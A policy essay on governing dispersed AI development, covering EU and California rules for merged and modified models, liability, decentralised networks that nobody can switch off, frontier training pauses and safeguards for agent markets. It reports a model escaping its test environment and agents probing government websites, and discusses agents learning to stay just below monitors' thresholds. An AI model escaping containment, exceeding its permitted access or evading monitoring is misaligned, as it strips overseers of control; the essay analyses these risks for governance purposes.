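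Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such rules reliably. A company would have to know how capable and how well protected a competitor's model is, but developers find it hard to measure even their own models. Some harm also grows with the number of users. For example, a second unprotected model that gives bad health advice causes more harm if it attracts new users, even if it can do nothing the first could not.

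The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model offers more than existing tools do. On that view, a risk becomes less suitable for a framework as substitutes for the model spread, even if the total danger is growing.

### Whom the law holds responsible

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops or commissions it and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. A company that builds the model into a product is only a downstream provider. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that when a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the consortium itself.

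Every provider must respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there, but the Act exempts free open-source models from these last two requirements. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must also test them, secure them and report incidents. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission still gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

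A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to match the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level of ability to rise. A model could therefore carry fewer duties than an equally capable one released two years earlier, even though it would be no less dangerous.

Under the one-third rule, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* also states, someone who modifies an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP becomes the provider of the changed model only if the modification uses more than

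6 × 10^24 / 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

About 470 H100 chips would need 100 days to do that much computing. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. Eight chips could reach the lower limit in 100 days. A publisher that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make small modifiers liable for far more paperwork.

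The new provider only has to document its own changes and data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the new provider takes on the full duties of testing and reporting. The Commission treats the one-third rule only as an indication of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

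California's SB 53 puts its duties on a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing on the model. The legislature acknowledged that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Three cases

Neither law settles who pays for damage. The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that American courts can still apply the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. The table applies these rules to three products of dispersed development.

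| Case | Who must test? | Who must report incidents? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained by anonymous contributors | Nobody below 10^25 FLOP; above it, the organiser, if there is one | The same | An identifiable organiser or uploader, if careless |
| Model merged from five parties' parts | Probably whoever publishes the merged model, above 10^25 FLOP | The same | The publisher first, then any careless contributor |
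| Service that combines others' models | Each model's provider, for its own model only | The same | The service, if careless; the model developers are harder to reach |

Teutonic-I is close to the case of anonymous contributors, since independent trainers improved it with data and methods they chose themselves. But Dendrite Holdings uploaded it under a free licence, and the recommended citation lists four people, so a regulator would know whom to contact. The uploader or organiser would probably be the provider if the release counted as commercial and the model as general-purpose. A model of this size would reach the Commission's 10^23 FLOP mark for general-purpose models after training on about 1.9 trillion tokens. The provider would then have to provide a summary of the training data, which would be hard to write because each trainer chose their own data. Nobody would have to test the model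 for dangerous abilities, and its documentation mentions no safety training.

A larger network might have no organiser. No single party could halt a model trained on the kind of network Pluralis plans, in which nobody holds all the weights. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls this the "No-Off Problem". The EU's duties to test and report would apply in law to a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but regulators might find nobody to enforce them against. If the network's terms clearly excluded the EU and a company built the model into a European product anyway, that company would become the model's provider and would have to document training in which it had no part.

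For the merged model, suppose that a foundation joins five parties' parts to the open-weight model from the example above. Each party used 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the original compute, so none of them becomes a provider. But the Commission counts all the compute behind merged weights:

6 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The Act therefore presumes that the merged model poses systemic risk. Whether the foundation is its provider depends on whose compute counts towards the one-third rule. The foundation itself used almost none, but the additions together amount to 83 per cent of the original model's compute. Counting them together makes more sense, because the rule is meant to identify models that have changed significantly and the Commission usually holds a consortium's coordinator responsible. If only the foundation's own compute counted, a model presumed to be among the most capable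 could have no provider.

The foundation could also avoid the threshold by distillation, which means training a new model on the merged model's answers. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count. If generating the answers and training the new model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total, the new model would be well below the threshold of 10^25.

California's definition leaves a wider gap. If five companies each trained a part with 3 × 10^25 operations, the merged model would pass 10^26 and count as a frontier model. Under a literal reading of the law, however, it might have no frontier developer, because no single company had used that much computation. A court might treat a formal joint venture as one developer, but it could hardly do so with five unconnected companies.

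A service like OpenRouter's Fusion does not train a model, so under EU law it is the provider of an AI system. Its duties depend on the system's intended use. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system marketed for general use counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses such as recruitment. From December 2027, a panel service that did not exclude those uses would have to meet the requirements for them. Those requirements address problems such as unfair hiring and are a poor substitute for testing whether the panel can break into computer networks.

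Under California's law, the service would not be a frontier developer. The developers of its member models would be if they used enough compute. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes together with other software unless the model "materially" contributed. If five models each did part of the work, every developer could argue that its model's part was minor.

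### Why testing the parts is not enough

People may be able to do more harm with several models together than with any one of them alone, as Williams and colleagues note. Suppose a harmful task has two stages. One model succeeds at the first stage 95 per cent of the time and at the second 5 per cent of the time, and another model does the reverse. Alone, each model completes the task in 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5 per cent of attempts. A user who gives each stage to the better model completes it in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. An evaluator who tests the models separately, and flags any that complete the task in at least 20 per cent of attempts, would pass both.

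An assessment of marginal risk should therefore measure what a new model adds to all the available models combined. Comparing it only with the best of them can be misleading, because a weak model may supply an ability the others lack. But evaluators cannot test every combination. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before varying the instructions, the tools or the order of the work.

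The behaviour of merged weights is no easier to predict. When TNG mixed two DeepSeek models, one trait appeared abruptly as R1's share passed about half. Tests of the original models, or of a slightly different mixture, can therefore miss how the final model behaves. Whoever assembles a product is in the best position to test it, because only they know which combination customers will use. If the product uses hosted models, they would also need to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed one.

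### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large developers as companies, such as any that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its models or systems, and report major decisions between those reports. Nobody would need to decide whether a merged or modified model counted as new. The rules could also cover risks that belong to no particular model, such as a stolen training method or a disloyal employee.

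Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and few companies are large enough to try it.

The main objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, is that company-based rules miss dangerous models from smaller developers. They admit they have no very good answer if such models become widespread. All three cases above could fall outside their rule. Covenant-72B's training run, for example, cost roughly one six-hundredth of the $1 billion in their rule. Regulating companies is a good way to monitor the frontier, but it becomes less useful as development disperses.

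The American government is considering a related idea, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Lawfare describes a design in which the body enforces its rules directly and developers can appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that its rules would be stifling. It would also fail to cover smaller developers if only frontier companies had to join.

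### Duties on assemblers, networks and hosts

A legislature could instead require whoever assembles or deploys a system to test it as a whole and report serious incidents. This would fill the gap for panel services and merged models. The objection is that the assembler often knows least about the parts and cannot repair a fault that arose in someone else's training run.

Such duties can also apply too broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans from developers, distributors and larger companies that use AI, for systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and many other services. Read literally, the bill might have required one of these companies to have an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the duty to large services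 that combine models for the public, but it would then not cover people who run a panel of models on their own computers.

The law could require the operators of a pooled network to register a training run, track its total compute and test saved copies of the model before they continue to pay contributors. This is practical only where someone has enough control over the run to do these things. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants restarted its projects from the published code, so a duty on one operator may move the work to another.

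A law could require sites that host downloads to verify who uploads a large model, keep records and remove models on official request. Regulating these sites is convenient because developers use them to reach the public. But a site cannot thoroughly test everything people upload, and a strict law would encourage it to delete useful research models to be safe. Users could also share copies directly or download them from another country. Removal would mostly affect casual users, and would do little unless it happened soon after release.

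### Liability

Making people pay for the harm they cause avoids the need to predict which combination will be dangerous. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have written a duty of reasonable care into law for developers of the largest models and let the state's attorney general seek damages. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree on whether regulation should replace this kind of liability or use it. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's separate proposal for private regulators that the government would license and review.

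Dispersed development weakens liability because a victim has to show whose carelessness caused the harm, which is harder when many developers contributed to the model. Even a victim who wins may recover little. If a court divided $1 billion of damages equally between the five contributors to a merged model, each would owe $200 million, and a non-profit among them with $5 million could pay only 2.5 per cent of its share. The court could instead let the victim collect everything from the richest contributor. That would compensate more people, but it would give wealthy companies a strong reason not to contribute to shared models, and anonymous contributors would still pay nothing.

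## Would a dispersed field be safer or more dangerous?

Compute thresholds, access controls and liability work less well when development disperses. That is a reason to prefer concentration only if the few frontier companies and the governments that oversee them use their power well. Supporters of dispersion doubt they will, and some also think a dispersed field would be safer.

### Concentrated AI as concentrated power

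The computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But Konwinski also sees danger in concentration, because AI is becoming a basic resource like electricity or the railways, and a handful of companies would decide who may use it and build on it. Konwinski accepts that many of their leaders are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system".

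Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could look for mistakes and challenge accepted methods. If researchers can study frontier models only by joining a few secretive companies, fewer people will find errors. Konwinski therefore wants a research commons with access to frontier-scale computing, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Its budget would be smaller than those of the largest companies, so it would mainly add independent researchers rather than new frontier developers.

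Trask expects networks of models to replace "loss of control" with "collective control", because each owner could withdraw its model at any time. He presents this as a safety benefit but barely develops the argument. The right to withdraw protects the models' owners, but it does little for outsiders harmed by the network if other owners keep their models in it.

Long gives the most detailed case for shared ownership, in the paper that also named the no-off problem. Contributors would pay for a model with computing and receive part of it in return. Long expects several benefits:

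- Fewer companies would shape what people believe. If most schools used AI tutors built on a few models, a pupil who asked whether oligopolies are bad would get an answer that one of those companies had shaped.
- Small countries could own part of a strong model and help to design it, instead of renting one that foreign companies and regulators control.
- Everyone would know the training data and methods, so users could check for hidden flaws.
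- Nobody could copy the weights and remove the safeguards, because no participant would hold all of them.
- Developers would race less, because they would get better results by pooling their computing.

The worry about concentration gained support in June 2026, when one letter from the US government to one company made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide for 19 days. This could not have happened to an open-weight model. But having many contributors does not ensure shared control. For example, three people approved upgrades to Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B.

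### More people who could do harm

A company can refuse a dangerous request only while it hosts the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a strong model runs on local hardware, nobody can enforce its safeguards, verify its purpose or detect that someone is using it to develop a weapon. This overstates the problem for the largest open-weight models, because most people can use them only through a host. But the warning does apply to a group that can afford two servers, and it will apply to many more people once smaller models become as capable.

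Each additional developer also makes its own decisions about safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how carefully they train and test it, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He hopes that good practice will spread through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

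That may work among companies that compete to hire the same few thousand people. It would have much less effect on an anonymous contributor to a pooled run, who has no staff to recruit or reputation to protect.

### Models that nobody can switch off

OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In a network without a central operator, nobody could give such an order. Long considers this inability to shut a model down, the "no-off problem", the most serious long-term risk of shared training.

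Suppose it takes 100 machines to hold one copy of a model and 2,000 machines have joined, so the network has 20 copies of each part. If owners withdraw 1,900 machines, the other 100 can keep the model running as long as they still hold every part between them. The model stops if all 20 machines with the same part leave at once, but a well-designed network would quickly copy any part that was becoming scarce.

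Sharing revenue with contributors makes a model harder to shut down, because they lose income if they leave and a profitable model attracts new contributors to replace those who do. Long also considers a model that might persuade people to contribute more computing power.

A government could try to stop a training run by joining it and sending bad updates. This would be expensive, but it could work if the network checked only some contributions and punished cheats by taking their deposits. If the network could easily check every contribution, the method would fail, and the only remaining option might be to physically cut the network's communications. So the better a network is protected against ordinary sabotage, the harder it is to stop in an emergency. Bad updates would also do nothing to a finished model.

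Open-weight models are easier to contain than such a network because using them at scale still requires data centres. Kryś and colleagues warn that the no-off problem gets worse when models act as agents. They add that developers of decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

The no-off problem might arise without any pooled training, since volunteers could download an open-weight model and run it together. Long cites Petals, a project that has run a 70-billion-weight model across volunteers' machines at up to six tokens per second. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights, so a network like Petals could not easily run it today. But running a model takes far less computing than training one, so for a near-frontier model, the problem may be more likely to arise this way than through pooled training.

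### Does shared ownership lower the risk?

Long concludes that shared training would reduce the overall risk despite the no-off problem. The paper lists benefits and dangers but does not estimate their size, so this conclusion is a judgement. Long works for Pluralis, which is building a network for shared training.

The claim that developers would stop racing assumes that pooled computing can exceed what any single company has. Long notes that Bitcoin's miners used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But mining machines cannot train AI models, and the money spent on them would buy only about half the data-centre capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. While pooled runs are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier runs, no leading company has a reason to give up its own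 model for a share in a common one. Several networks could also race against each other.

Transparency depends on the organisers, and Teutonic-I's many trainers disclosed far less than Marin's single team. Even if the data were published, a contributor could still plant a hidden flaw. Long acknowledges that nobody yet has an effective way to prove at frontier scale that a contributor did the work honestly.

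Preventing anyone from obtaining the weights would be a real advantage over open release, if it worked. But the safeguards would then depend on the owners. Owners with more computing power would have more influence, as Long accepts, and all owners would profit from additional use.

Shared training could plausibly distribute power more widely, but the evidence does not show that it would lower risk overall. The question matters little in practice for now, because no pooled run has produced a model capable enough to be very dangerous without an off-switch. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad, but suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and people can develop adequate defences.

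### Slowing down

In 2026 two leading companies interrupted their own training.

| When | Company | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | A model had escaped its closed test environment, and another might have reached a critical level of hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models | Its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways |
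| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describe the August pause. KQED covers the OpenAI document in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic paused pretraining without being prompted by an incident, according to Amodei's announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

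The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, is more sceptical. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay. This is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay.

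A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research, should have more effect because it slows the research itself. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland expects that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, for which the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These forecasts are uncertain and assume that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model.

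A pause by one company delays a dangerous capability at most until the next company reaches it. Suppose three companies would reach the capability in months 0, 3 and 5. If the first pauses for six months, the capability arrives in month 3. If the second does too, it arrives in month 5. If ten developers were within a month of one another, a pause by the leader would delay the capability by less than a month.

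Agreement also becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of joining a pause and they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is 73 per cent with three developers and 12 per cent with twenty. In practice each decision depends on the others, and even a few companies find it difficult to agree. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about possibly coordinating a pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach.

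Some people in the industry support a pause. Reece (2026) quotes a July letter in which employees of several frontier companies argue that society "may need the option to buy time". Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, with little preparation. This is plausible because so few companies are involved. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. The agreement would include verification because neither country trusts the other. The limit on training would work only while dangerous models need very large training runs.

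However, a slowdown could happen without concentration. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. Governments could still count and inspect a few dozen known developers, but not thousands of anonymous ones.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

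Governments can also prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner recommends this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* because controls on a given level of capability get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants but end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

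Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads widely. The table shows an example for hacking, assuming that a company's tests give two months' warning and that the open-weight lag is 148 days, the time between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| −2 | Tests suggest that the next closed model will have the capability |
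| 0 | The closed model appears, and selected defenders start to use it |
| 5 | An equally capable open-weight model appears, for anyone who can rent or buy a few servers |
| up to 12 | A model small enough for a home graphics card catches up |

Defenders then have five months with the closed model, or seven months from the first warning. Suppose the model quickly finds 10,000 serious flaws and software maintainers can repair 1,000 a month. They will have repaired half by the time the open-weight model appears. A lag of two months would leave time for only 2,000 repairs, and a lag of eight months for 8,000. If governments and companies paid for twice as many maintainers, they could repair all 10,000 in five months. Extending the lag by a month instead would add only 1,000 repairs.

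Toner recommends lengthening the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier and delaying its spread for a limited time. The suggested uses of that time include training the operators of power grids and water systems, planning for recovery after large cyberattacks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines against many viruses at once. Toner, who is not an expert in these fields, offers the list only as a sketch. Much of this work takes years, so governments would have to begin long before a particular capability appeared.

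A pause at the frontier can shorten the buffer. If closed developers stop for six weeks and open-weight developers keep to their schedule, defenders have the stronger model for three and a half months instead of five. If open-weight developers train their models on the closed models' answers, the pause will delay those models too, and defenders will lose less time or none. A company may still be right to pause if its aim is to keep control of its own model rather than to stop criminals.

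Toner's essay says that its approach does not cover loss of control. The approach might also fail against misuse if rapid progress brought several new threats within a few years, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar position with a different argument. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model is badly aligned or misused. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand the resulting harm, the most neglected of these defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defined resilience as the capacity to adapt, and treated adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself.

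Kapoor and colleagues also expect institutions to change more slowly than AI improves, which limits how fast AI can transform society. This lag may be bad for security, because a hospital stays vulnerable until it has tested and installed a software repair, while a criminal can use a new model the day it is released. Still, repaired software and better disease monitoring help whether an attack comes from one company's model, an open-weight model or a panel. They do little against a government or company that uses its control over AI to gain political power.

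### Rules for markets of agents

If general ability emerges from many cooperating agents, as the patchwork hypothesis suggests, testing each model separately will not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for markets in which agents hire one another:

1. **The design of the market.** Agents trade inside a closed environment with guarded connections to the outside. Each has an identity tied to a verified legal owner. Before a high-stakes job it deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when, for example, transactions suddenly surge, as they do on stock exchanges.
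2. **Minimum standards for agents.** An authorised person must be able to interrupt an agent, along with any work it has passed to others. Agents also have to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or messages.
3. **Monitoring.** Overseers watch for groups of agents that suddenly solve much harder problems or gather resources. They keep some of their warning signs secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below the limits.
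4. **Outside regulation.** The law could hold a group of agents liable as a single body, like a company. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them.

A simple calculation shows when a bond would deter an agent's owner. If cheating brings a gain G and the overseer catches it with probability q, the bond B must satisfy

B > G / q

If fraud would gain someone $10,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, the bond has to be more than $50,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. This could prevent ordinary fraud, but not an attacker who wants to cause damage and does not mind losing the money.

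Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses one attack in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past them all. Tomašev and colleagues set the same condition, but it may be hard to meet because some of the overseers would be AI models, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single very capable model, because overseers can observe messages and payments more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This is a reasonable argument for one kind of dispersion, but it requires the agents to trade in a market that overseers can monitor. Agents on private computers could avoid that market and its costs. Even within the market, careful agents would be slower and more expensive, so customers might choose careless ones unless safety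 certificates were worth paying for.

The market would also need a central authority to register agents and stop them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over that authority. Dispersed agents would still have a single point of failure, much like the concentration that supporters of dispersion want to avoid.

The evidence for these safeguards is indirect. Financial markets use circuit breakers, deposits and insurance, and researchers have tested defences for individual agents. But the paper does not test the combined system, and it acknowledges that many of the measures are not yet fully developed in practice. It recommends starting with small, controllable markets.

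### Facts and values

The disagreement about dispersion is partly factual. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and opposes halting development entirely because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China will last, and therefore wants an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will soon automate open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests. Lifland's forecasts assume much faster automation. Further tests can narrow that disagreement, and future releases will show whether open-weight developers keep up without learning from closed models.

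People may still disagree when they accept the same facts. Suppose that everyone agreed on these invented chances for the next decade:

| | Someone uses AI to seize lasting power | Someone uses AI to kill very large numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated field | 2% | 1% |
| Dispersed field | 0.5% | 4% |

Dispersion lowers the chance of a lasting seizure of power by 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of the attack by 3. It is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks the seizure of power would be more than twice as bad as the attack. Konwinski and Trask worry most about a seizure of power, while the Arms Control Association worries most about an attack. Toner worries about both, and supports short delays but not the permanent surveillance that a lasting ban on dangerous models would require.
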